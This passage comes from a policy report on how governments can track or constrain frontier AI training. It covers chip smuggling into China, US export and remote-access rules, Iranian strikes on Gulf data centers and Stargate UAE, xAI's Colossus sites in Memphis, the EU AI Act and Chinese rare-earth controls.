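Epoch AI published the best current estimate of chip smuggling in April 2026. It estimated that smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s had reached China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million), making up about a third of all the computing power in the country. Epoch AI based this figure on both the supply and demand sides of the trade.

The supply-end estimate starts from indictments and press investigations, which together allege that about 282,000 H100-equivalents were diverted or went missing. It subtracts for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then adds for undetected smuggling, assuming that journalists and the authorities found about a quarter of the total. This gives 530,000. The Chinese-end estimate multiplies the likely number of dealers by the likely sales of each, which gives 700,000. The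 final estimate averages the two, with more weight on the supply end.

About nine-tenths of the alleged diversion comes from only two cases, and neither is proven. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, from a British research institute, reports that in one case the authorities arrested a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro and two colleagues on March 19, 2026. Prosecutors say they diverted servers to China through Taiwan and Southeast Asia, using false documents and, during audits, dummy equipment. The indictment alleges that $2.5 billion worth of servers went to a front company that had no room to store or use so many, and that "most of the servers" were diverted to China, including $510 million worth in April and May 2025. According to Epoch AI, the US Bureau of Industry and Security had put a hold on shipments to the front company long before the indictment became public, so the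 government evidently already knew something about this route.

The other case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap of about 50,000 chips needs explaining, but it does not establish that they are in China. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, says that the company's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

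Trade statistics provide some evidence of smuggling that doesn't depend on either case. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI says only that the gap is consistent with smuggling, and two countries' trade figures can also disagree for harmless reasons.

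Dealers in China also advertise fairly openly, because selling restricted chips is legal there. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security found 132 listings on three online marketplaces (CNAS 2025). Sellers' claims about their stock implied around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but the researchers considered the data unreliable.

The total number of smuggled chips matters less to a government trying to stop one particular run than the share it would have to intercept. V4-Pro's cluster would be about 1% of Epoch AI's central estimate of that total. If officials had stopped nine-tenths of the smuggled chips, the rest would still have been enough for ten clusters of that size. DeepSeek also needs chips for experiments and unreleased models, which usually take far more computing than a final training run. Tighter enforcement could therefore have slowed the company's research, but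 it would have had to be almost perfect to rule out the V4-Pro run.

### Rented computing and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese developer could also use American chips without bringing any into China. Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models on Nvidia chips in data centers there and carry the finished models home. Malaysia's government said it was verifying the reports.

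Renting computers in this way was generally lawful. BIS had concluded in January 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that American controls therefore did not stop a foreign data center from serving a customer who could not legally receive the chips.

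Unemployment Labs cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwells were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, at a cost of more than $2.5 billion. That would be roughly 90,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than the capacity now operating at Horinger, and it would not be included in a survey of sites in China.

Washington first dealt with chip purchases by Chinese companies abroad. On May 31, 2026, the Commerce Department said that its license requirement for advanced chips covered the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that this had been the rule since 2023. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* notes that data centers could keep using chips that had already arrived, and suppliers could keep servicing the equipment.

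BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026, goes further. It requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s or 300 B200s. A run the size of V4-Pro's would use seven or eight times that much.

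A developer might try to rent just under 750 H100-equivalents from each of several companies. BIS anticipated this by counting data centers together if they are linked and work as a unified whole, so the developer could not easily run a single large model across them. The developer could still use unconnected sites for experiments.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show people. This exemption may be hard to police because a supplier or data center would have to know what a customer's chips were computing, and the same chips can run a recommender system one week and train a language model the next.

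Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the transaction. BIS also says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further license requirements or a lower status in the export control system. These threats use coercion to support denial, and they may work on governments that want more American chips and access to American customers.

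BIS makes a similar threat to data centers that already serve Chinese companies. Those that want to continue must obtain a license within 90 days of November 19, by about February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". BIS is thus using future shipments to influence what operators do with the chips they already have. The threat could work against a Malaysian company that plans to expand, but it would have little effect on one that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements contestable, so operators may challenge them.

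### What the controls have achieved

Supporters of the controls can point to how little computing power China has. Epoch AI's central estimate is that all the chips smuggled into China over two years provided about as much as one American laboratory, xAI, had at the end of 2025, or 3% of the world total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates the whole country's computing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents by counting chips and about 2.8 million by adding up workloads. Colossus 2 alone has about 1.1 million.

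China's own factories have not made up the difference. IFP estimates that Chinese output of AI chips was between 1% and 4% of American production in 2025 and expects it to be only 1% to 2% in 2026. Saif Khan, another former National Security Council official, told Reuters that the reliance on smuggled Blackwells underlined the shortfall of Chinese chips. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs".

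The controls also raise prices. Epoch AI suggests that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. DePue derives a price of about $70,000 per Blackwell from the ByteDance deal, so 2,500 of them would cost $175 million, and the smuggler's markup might add $90 million to $175 million. A developer with good financing can pay that markup.

Critics reply that a shortage of chips did not prevent DeepSeek from training V4. Efficient training has made the shortage less of a constraint. V3 needed only 2,048 chips of a type that Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier American rules, and V4-Pro probably needed about as many Blackwells. The controls appear to have limited how much Chinese developers can do at once, including how many experiments they can run and how many users they can serve. There is much less evidence that the controls have kept developers from training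 any particular model.

The other main criticism is that the controls encourage China to replace American chips with its own. Chinese suppliers are growing. CFi.CN's *DeepSeek生产级推理落地 昇腾出货翻倍带动产业链上行* (2026), a Chinese market report, says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, twice as many as a year earlier, and reached 28% of the domestic market. According to figures it cites from the research firm IDC, Chinese makers supplied 41% of the accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, and about half of those came from Huawei.

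These shares measure China's market rather than the world's output, so they are compatible with IFP's much lower figures. They also count cards without adjusting for performance, and a B200 does more than three times as much work as Huawei's 910C. They probably exclude smuggled cards.

It is harder to say how much of this growth the controls caused. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted the imports. That suggests the Chinese government wants domestic chips even when American ones are available, which weakens the argument that selling more would keep China dependent. But the shortage has also given companies such as DeepSeek a strong commercial reason to make Huawei's chips work.

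DeepSeek seems to be succeeding at this, at least for serving users. In December 2026 it released the software it uses to run a newer model, V4.1 Flash, on Huawei's Ascend 950, and said the system was already handling substantial traffic. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that users typically waited 277 milliseconds for the first word of an answer over a two-hour period. In the state-run Global Times, Chu's *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (2026) reports DeepSeek as saying its operations had confirmed that Chinese chips could deliver inference "at the highest standards".

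None of this was training, and the same software also supports Blackwell. Still, moving inference to Huawei's chips could help DeepSeek train larger models. CFi.CN's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) describes using Ascend chips to answer users and the Nvidia chips this frees to develop new models. A developer with a fixed stock of smuggled chips could then use a larger share of them for training without importing more.

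There is also some evidence of training without Nvidia chips. Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialized AI chips, and DePue found no Nvidia trace in the released weights. But the weights of the newest models he could read from Alibaba, Tencent and three other Chinese companies still matched training on Nvidia's Hopper chips.

### DeepSeek and the five conditions

Recognition was better than at Horinger. American officials identified the developer, the type of chip and the probable region before the model came out, which satellite images could hardly have done for a cluster of this size. Outsiders got technical confirmation only seven months after the release, and only because DeepSeek publishes its weights. DePue could not test a model whose weights were kept secret, and a company that knew his method could presumably generate the starting numbers on a different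 machine. According to The Decoder, Nvidia is developing a feature to track the location of its chips, which might expose a smuggled cluster sooner but would not give anyone the power to turn it off.

The United States does have leverage, because Chinese developers still want Nvidia chips and pay a premium for them. Countries the chips pass through have leverage too. Malaysia does not make Blackwells, but its customs officers can stop a server at the port, so a country without a frontier chip industry may have more influence over a Chinese training run than one would expect from its own technology.

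Timing was the clearest failure. DeepSeek was already training the model when The Information published its report, and had finished by the time the official spoke to Reuters. Training V4-Flash would have taken only six to eight weeks on the number of chips DePue estimates. The American government took much longer to respond. Prosecutors brought the Super Micro case almost a year after the shipments it describes, and the rule on rented computing came seven months after V4's release, by which time anyone could have downloaded the model.

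In the winter when the American government learned, or at least confirmed, that DeepSeek had America's best chips, it was also preparing to sell China the second best. There is a reasonable argument for that policy, but it is hard to reconcile with a serious attempt to stop Chinese frontier training. Some members of Congress doubt that officials acted firmly enough against smuggling. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of the investigation into Megaspeed.

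How long withholding Nvidia chips gives leverage over DeepSeek depends on Huawei. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027. They also report that only a fraction of Huawei's chips and memory meet their intended specification, so the company sells the weaker ones in lower grades. Withholding Nvidia chips should therefore still hurt DeepSeek considerably for perhaps another year or two.

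## The Abu Dhabi AI campus: American supply terms and Iranian strikes

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building what would be the largest AI campus outside the United States, but it makes none of the chips the campus will use. The U.S. and UAE governments announced the project in May 2025, during President Trump's visit there. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Abu Dhabi site will eventually have a capacity of 5 gigawatts, and the Emirati AI company G42 leads the consortium behind it. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, so the campus is effectively a national project.

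The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion cluster with a planned capacity of 1 gigawatt, and OpenAI is expected to use it. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* estimates that the first two buildings will have 200 megawatts of IT power and about 253,000 H100-equivalents. That is three times the computing capacity now running at Horinger, on only slightly more electricity. A 90-day run on all of these chips would use about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the rough formula used for Horinger, more than Grok 4 took. At 1 gigawatt, which Epoch AI expects around January 2028, the site would have about two million H100-equivalents, nearly twice as many as Colossus 2 has today. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) says the full campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand.

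Two foreign governments have some power over the Abu Dhabi campus. The United States decides whether it gets chips. Iran, across the Gulf, can reach the campus with missiles and drones. In 2026, Iran attacked other data centers in the region and threatened this one.

### What the UAE gave up for the chips

The UAE got access to Nvidia's AI chips and other advanced American technology in return for agreeing to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centers in the United States, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Stargate is a joint venture between OpenAI, the software company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

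G42 began moving away from China well before this agreement. It had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. In December 2023 its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. Within months it had sold its Chinese investments. Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* notes that Microsoft said in 2024 it would invest $1.5 billion in G42.

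The large chip approval came on November 19, 2025, when the Commerce Department authorized G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips and gave the Saudi company Humain the same allowance. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made both approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said that BIS would monitor compliance, but it did not list the requirements. *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo from the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, recommends publicizing them. Until the requirements are public, outsiders can see that G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and got American chips, but they can't check how complete the break with China is or what would cause Washington to stop the shipments.

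### Why the terms worked

The UAE could fill the campus only with American chips. It has no chip industry, and China could not have supplied enough even if it had wanted to. Providing the equivalent of two million H100s would take around 2.7 million of Huawei's 910C chips, about three times as many as the company had sold by the end of March 2026. Nearly all of those presumably went to customers in China, where chips were already scarce. DeepSeek could get banned American chips through smugglers, or perhaps by renting, because it needed only a few thousand for a run. A campus of this size would need hundreds of thousands, and it has to operate openly, with Nvidia and Oracle as partners.

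Staged deliveries strengthen the American position because G42 will have to keep asking for permission. A GB300 has roughly the same 8-bit speed as a B200, or about 2.5 H100s, so 35,000 of them come to nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill about a third of the first two buildings. Epoch AI notes that reported export agreements would let G42, Oracle or both buy 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. At 2.5 H100-equivalents each, a year's allowance would fill the first two buildings almost exactly. Filling the whole first phase with chips of that class would take eight years, so Epoch AI's projection for 2028 depends on Washington allowing either much more powerful chips or more of them.

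The timing also favored the seller. Builders began clearing the land in June 2025, and a satellite image from November 16, three days before the approval, shows both buildings partly complete. G42 and its partners had therefore committed a good deal of money to halls that would be worth little without American chips. The United States had its strongest influence before the chips arrived, whereas in DeepSeek's case it acted mostly after the chips had gone.

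The US government should also be able to learn far more about this site than about any in China. The buyer has to report to it, and American companies will supply and use the equipment, so it does not have to infer the number of chips from rooftop fans. If OpenAI trained a model in Abu Dhabi, the government could question its executives in San Francisco and, with the right legal authority, order them to stop. It would have less control if G42 trained its own model on chips it already owned, and would mostly have to threaten to withhold the next shipment, as with the Malaysian data centers that serve Chinese customers.

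But the United States has used this leverage to choose the UAE's partners, and has never tried to limit what anyone trains there. The Middle East Institute's memo argues that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI, and that the United States must therefore expand its partnerships in the Gulf to outscale China. A government that accepts this argument is unlikely to want the campus to stand empty, and it could also lose Emirati investment in American data centers. The UAE could reasonably believe a threat to stop shipments over Huawei equipment, but it might find the same threat over the size of a training run much less credible, at least while American companies were attempting larger runs at home.

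### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Accepting the American terms also tied the UAE's AI plans more closely to the United States, which went to war with Iran less than a year later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| February 28 | The United States and Israel attack Iran |
| March 1 | Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and another drone damages one in Bahrain |
| Early April | Iran publishes a video threatening Stargate UAE |
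| July 21 | Iran says it has destroyed Amazon's main data center in Bahrain with cruise missiles |
| September 11 | Reuters reports that the UAE is redesigning its AI campus |
| September 15 | Amazon says it cannot restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones |

The March strikes hit data centers run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) reports that drones struck the two UAE buildings directly, while a drone that landed nearby damaged the one in Bahrain. Amazon described structural damage, lost power and, in some cases, water damage from putting out fires. Banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps had outages of more than 24 hours, according to *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) says these were probably the first deliberate air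 strikes on data centers.

Amazon divides each region of its cloud into at least three "availability zones", physically separate groups of data centers within 100 kilometers of one another. If one data center fails, others take over its work. This protects customers well against a fire or a power cut, but zones that close together are all within range of the same missiles. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that Amazon told customers the damage in Bahrain covered several zones and exceeded what the services were designed to withstand.

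Early reports about the recovery were too hopeful. Two days after the drones struck, Amazon said recovery in the UAE was progressing. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) reports that six months later the company said it had "exhausted every option" for recovering data that customers had not moved out of Bahrain in time. Amazon had also given up on data held only in the UAE zone mec1-az2, though it was still trying to recover what it could at its other UAE sites.

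It isn't clear which attack did most of the damage in Bahrain. Press reports in September mostly blamed the March drones, but in March Amazon mentioned damage to only one facility there. Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that claimed both attacks, said in July that it had fired several cruise missiles at Amazon's "central data infrastructure". CNBC could not verify this at the time (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, 2026, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). The damage spread from one facility to several zones, which suggests that later strikes made it considerably worse.

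Most customers kept working. From the first days, Amazon advised them to move to other regions, and by September most of those in the UAE had done so by restoring backups or copying data that they could still reach. Those who lost data permanently had their only copy in an affected zone. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying that it is replacing the damaged infrastructure and will give an update on its services "in the coming months".

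### The threat to Stargate UAE

In early April an IRGC general, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, released a video with satellite imagery of the Stargate campus and a map of its location. Small Wars Journal dates the video to April 3, while *Big Tech's Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, dates it to April 7. An on-screen message said that nothing stayed hidden from Iranian sight, "though hidden by Google". The map put the campus near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed the location to Reuters, which said it had not been publicly known.

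Keeping the campus's address quiet had probably never offered much protection, because Iran needed only to match a very large building site with a well-known project. The plans called for a campus of about 26 square kilometers, and a satellite had clearly photographed the construction the previous November. The project's backers had also announced its size, cost and partners, and had displayed a model of it at an energy conference.

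Zolfaghari said Iran would strike the campus if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. Iran was trying to protect its own infrastructure, and did not demand that OpenAI or the UAE stop building the campus. Iran's threat may have had some effect on Washington, but a ceasefire followed within days, and there is no good way to separate the threat's influence from everything else in the negotiations.

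When fighting resumed in July, Iran attacked an Amazon data center in Bahrain. Sputnik's *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, says the IRGC was retaliating for American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Those strikes seem close to the condition in the April video, though an unfinished plant supplies no electricity and Iran may not have counted it. Even so, there are no reports that Iran has ever hit the Stargate campus.

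### How far the strikes resemble stopping a training run

Amazon's damaged sites were ordinary cloud facilities, and nobody has reported that an attack on them interrupted the training of a large model. The IRGC said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. The Iranian news agency Fars said the purpose in Bahrain was to identify the data centers' role in the enemy's military and intelligence activities. Kahn reports that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence functions, but outsiders don't know whether the strikes affected that work. It would be inference with an existing model.

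Iran was also already at war with the United States, so attacking an American company's building added little to its risks. A government at peace would at least risk starting a war by doing the same. Neither the UAE nor Bahrain has nuclear weapons. None of these conditions would hold for an attack on Horinger or Colossus 2.

The strikes do provide evidence about how easily someone can disable a data center. Guards, fences and cameras keep out intruders but don't stop drones. An attacker also doesn't have to reach the servers, because knocking out some of the chillers could take a data center fully offline, according to Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Chillers stand outdoors, and Epoch AI's analysts count them from above to estimate a site's power, so a good capacity estimate also provides a fairly good list of targets.

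If drones had hit a site like Stargate UAE in the sixth week of a training run, the run would have stopped immediately. The developer could not have expected simply to wait for repairs, because Amazon's sites were still out of service after six months, longer than most frontier runs take. But it would probably not have lost the model. Developers regularly save the weights during training, and one with a recent copy in another country would have lost a few hours or days of work, much like the Amazon customers who had backups.

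An interrupted training run would still need somewhere to continue. Amazon's customers could move to other regions because each needed only a small amount of capacity. Few companies have 250,000 spare H100-equivalents, though OpenAI has other large sites and might be able to pause other work. A purely Emirati project would have no second site of that size, at least for now. Replacing the chips in the first two buildings would take the entire reported annual allowance of 100,000.

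An attack would therefore do the most damage if the supplier refused to replace the chips. In the Gulf, the supplier was the United States, which sided with the country under attack and had strong reason to approve new chips. The same strike on a developer that the United States wanted to stop might set that developer back by years, unless it could buy chips elsewhere.

### Dispersal, burial and air defenses

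Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. Six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, described the results to Reuters in September. According to The Straits Times, the UAE will probably replace the single campus with a network of data centers across the country. It is considering building some of them underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast, have mountains.

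Planners are also adding drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming equipment. They may use blast-resistant concrete and install extra backup power and cooling, which would help with the exposed chillers. The first phase will continue at the original site with some added protection, so the redesign mainly affects the other 4 gigawatts. Reuters could not find out how close the new plan was to final or how it would affect costs and schedules.

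G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" to meet security and resilience standards. It neither confirmed nor denied the redesign. OpenAI said it was making "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" for the UAE's AI plans.

Dispersal protects a project mainly by reducing how much each strike can destroy. If the remaining 4 gigawatts were split equally among ten sites, an attacker who destroyed one would remove a tenth of that capacity, and would have to get through another set of defenses to remove the next tenth. The sites could still work together on a single run, probably with little delay, since distances within the UAE are much shorter than in Epoch AI's example from the eastern United States. Each site would keep a full copy of the model, so losing one would slow the run without ending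 it.

However, dispersal would do much less to hide the project from analysts. Each of those ten sites would have 400 megawatts, more than twice what is now running at Horinger and far too much for a satellite search to miss above ground. Underground sites would be harder to measure, because analysts could no longer use the size of the building as a check and a tunnel entrance gives little idea of how many servers are behind it. But the servers' heat would still have to be released, and the excavation, power lines and cooling equipment would all be difficult to conceal. Burial would protect a site from missiles better than it would hide it from satellites, and Iran has buried parts of its own nuclear programme for protection.

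All the new sites would also remain within Iran's reach. One expert quoted by The Next Web suggested the more complete solution of building some of the capacity in other countries. That would suit a company like OpenAI, but the UAE wants data centers on its own soil partly so it can control them.

### Building under threat

Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran meant the March strikes to create hesitation about the UAE's AI infrastructure, and that the strikes failed to do so. Construction progress mostly supports him. State-backed companies took measures to protect workers at the height of the war and kept building the campus throughout, according to the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi*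 (2026) still expected the first phase to start operating before the end of the year, and Epoch AI estimates December 2026 for the first 200 megawatts.

But Soliman was writing in May, before the July missiles, Amazon's data losses and the redesign. Since then there have been more signs of hesitation, especially among the Americans. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had not signed a lease for its part of the campus, more than a year after the announcement. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which summarizes the report, says OpenAI was expected to take 20% of the full campus, which would be the entire first gigawatt. Another summary, ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI приостановила планы по аренде центра обработки данных в ОАЭ* (2026), says the Journal reported that the deal appeared to be on hold and that OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's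 request for comment.

OpenAI could be making good progress, as it says, without having signed a lease, since builders can finish a hall before a tenant commits to it. The war may not be the only reason for the delay. OpenAI was looking for new funding that autumn, and a company choosing where to spend tens of billions of dollars has to consider its own finances. Still, even though no drone reached the campus, the attack on someone else's data centers may have made its most important customer more cautious.

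OpenAI has not left the UAE. On November 2, 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, signed several agreements in Abu Dhabi in the presence of the crown prince. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI's Altman signs UAE energy, government deals amid Gulf funding push* (2026) describes the main one, a multiyear partnership with G42 and the Abu Dhabi National Oil Company to use AI throughout the oil company's operations. The partnership does not commit OpenAI to training models in the UAE, but it makes a break between OpenAI and G42 look unlikely.

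Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished first phase could connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. He is describing inference, so the site may never host a frontier training run, even though it will have enough chips for one. Iran's threat would have been much the same whether the site trained models or only ran them.

### Fewer pictures of the Gulf

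The war also reduced what the public can see. In March the American satellite company Planet Labs began delaying its images of the Middle East by 14 days, to keep adversaries from using them in attacks on the United States and its allies. In April the US government asked all satellite imagery providers to withhold images of the conflict region indefinitely, and Planet Labs agreed to withhold those taken since March 9 (Al-Monitor, 2026). By July the company was restoring access, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026).

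*US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) relays a New York Times report that in the autumn the Trump administration was again pressing companies to withhold high-resolution images of conflict zones. At the start of December commercial satellite companies were limiting their coverage of the Middle East, and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reports official concern that Iran uses the images to aim precisely at American military sites. Withholding the images leaves the same gap in the public record whether the motive is to protect troops or to conceal the effects of strikes.

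Because of the war, the commercial directory Data Center Map now also gives addresses and coordinates in parts of the Middle East only to paying clients. Its entry *Stargate UAE* places the campus only "within the proximity of Abu Dhabi".

These restrictions have probably hindered independent analysts more than Iran. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) describes how the Washington Post documented damage to at least 228 structures and pieces of equipment at American military sites in the Gulf. Because American commercial images were unavailable, its reporters started from 128 satellite images published by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against images from Sentinel-2, a free European service. Iran evidently had a source of good images. Sentinel-2's pixels are about ten meters across, so its images can confirm that a large building has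 burned but are too coarse for counting the fans on its roof.

Epoch AI's directory has seven high-resolution images of Horinger, a Chinese company's data center in Inner Mongolia, but only one of the American-backed Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi, taken in November 2025, before the war. Epoch AI does not explain the gap, and the restrictions may not account for all of it. Its December date for the first two buildings is projected from an image more than a year old, and anyone who wants to know whether they have opened will have to rely largely on G42 and OpenAI.

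## Colossus in Tennessee: what foreigners and local authorities can do about an American site

For most governments, the United States is the great power whose training runs they cannot stop. xAI, now part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, built two of the country's largest data centers in Memphis, Tennessee. Foreign governments can see both sites clearly but have few ways to affect them. Residents of Memphis and neighboring Mississippi, who live under the same laws as the company, have been fighting it over the sites' gas turbines since 2025.

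### Colossus and Colossus 2

xAI built the first site, Colossus, in a former Electrolux factory. Epoch AI notes that the company reportedly finished the initial cluster in 122 days, after hearing that it would take two years. Work on Colossus 2, a few miles away, began in February 2025. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

| Date | Site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
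|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 139 MW | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW | 200,000 |
| July 2025 | Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 2027 (projection) | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

Colossus 2 is the largest known site by computing capacity, but not by electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts it slightly behind a 1,037-megawatt site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon built for the AI developer Anthropic. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The rough formula used for Horinger gives about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for a 90-day run on all of Colossus 2's chips, seven times as much as was used to train Grok 4.

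Outsiders know the hardware here much better than at Horinger, because SpaceX described it to investors. Its filing lists a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors using 210 megawatts. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in a satellite image from September 2025, enough to cool about 200 megawatts of hardware, which agrees well with the filing. The city's utility has also published a Google Earth image of Colossus 1 with the substations marked. The Federation of American Scientists noticed a third substation about as large as one rated at 150 megawatts and inferred that it could supply about the same amount. The utility's announcement broadly confirmed this.

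As at Horinger, the images show little about who is using the chips. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to take all of Colossus 1's capacity, but Epoch AI saw no major changes at the site between February and June. Colossus 2 now serves Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as well as its owner. A foreign government that wanted to stop one company's training run there would first have to find out which part of the site the company was using, and when.

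### Access to the European market

The European Union can restrict a company's access to a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company trained it. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. All of Colossus 2's chips working together would pass that threshold in a little over six hours. The developer of a model with systemic risk has to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

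A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Since developers allocate computing power well in advance, the Commission could learn of a run before it ends. It could also be more certain of the run's purpose than any satellite image would allow.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and test a model itself, if necessary with access to the source code. It can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability in the EU or withdraw it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

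None of these powers would let the Commission halt a training run in Tennessee. The Act exempts research and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could also give up European sales, or keep the model for purely internal use.

In spring 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country for about a month. The company restored the service after improving its privacy disclosures and controls, but the order did not stop it from training models in the United States. If the European Commission threatened to exclude a developer from the whole EU market, the developer would stand to lose far more revenue, which might make a planned run less attractive. But a developer that expects its next model to be extremely valuable may risk that loss and train it anyway.

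### Chinese rare earths

China has more direct leverage over the hardware. It refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals that go into the magnets, lasers and polishing materials used in chipmaking. On October 9, 2025, its commerce ministry announced that companies in other countries would need a Chinese license to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the goods' value. The ministry would decide case by case on uses in advanced chips and in AI with potential military applications. The United States controls chips in a similar way, by claiming authority over foreign goods that contain or depend on American technology.

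Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea three weeks later, and China then suspended the October rules until November 10, 2026. For the same year, the United States suspended its rule extending export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. China had used its control of a material to change American policy, which few other countries could have done. But it sought relief from trade restrictions, and the bargain did not limit what American companies could train.

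If China enforced the October rules, they would affect future chips but not the hardware already in Memphis. The bargain also left in place China's narrower controls from April 2025, which cover yttrium, a metal used in heat-resistant coatings for gas turbine blades. Colossus 2 depends heavily on gas turbines, so a severe shortage could delay its expansion and make repairs harder. Working turbines would keep running until they needed new parts.

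### Chips, memory and lithography from allies

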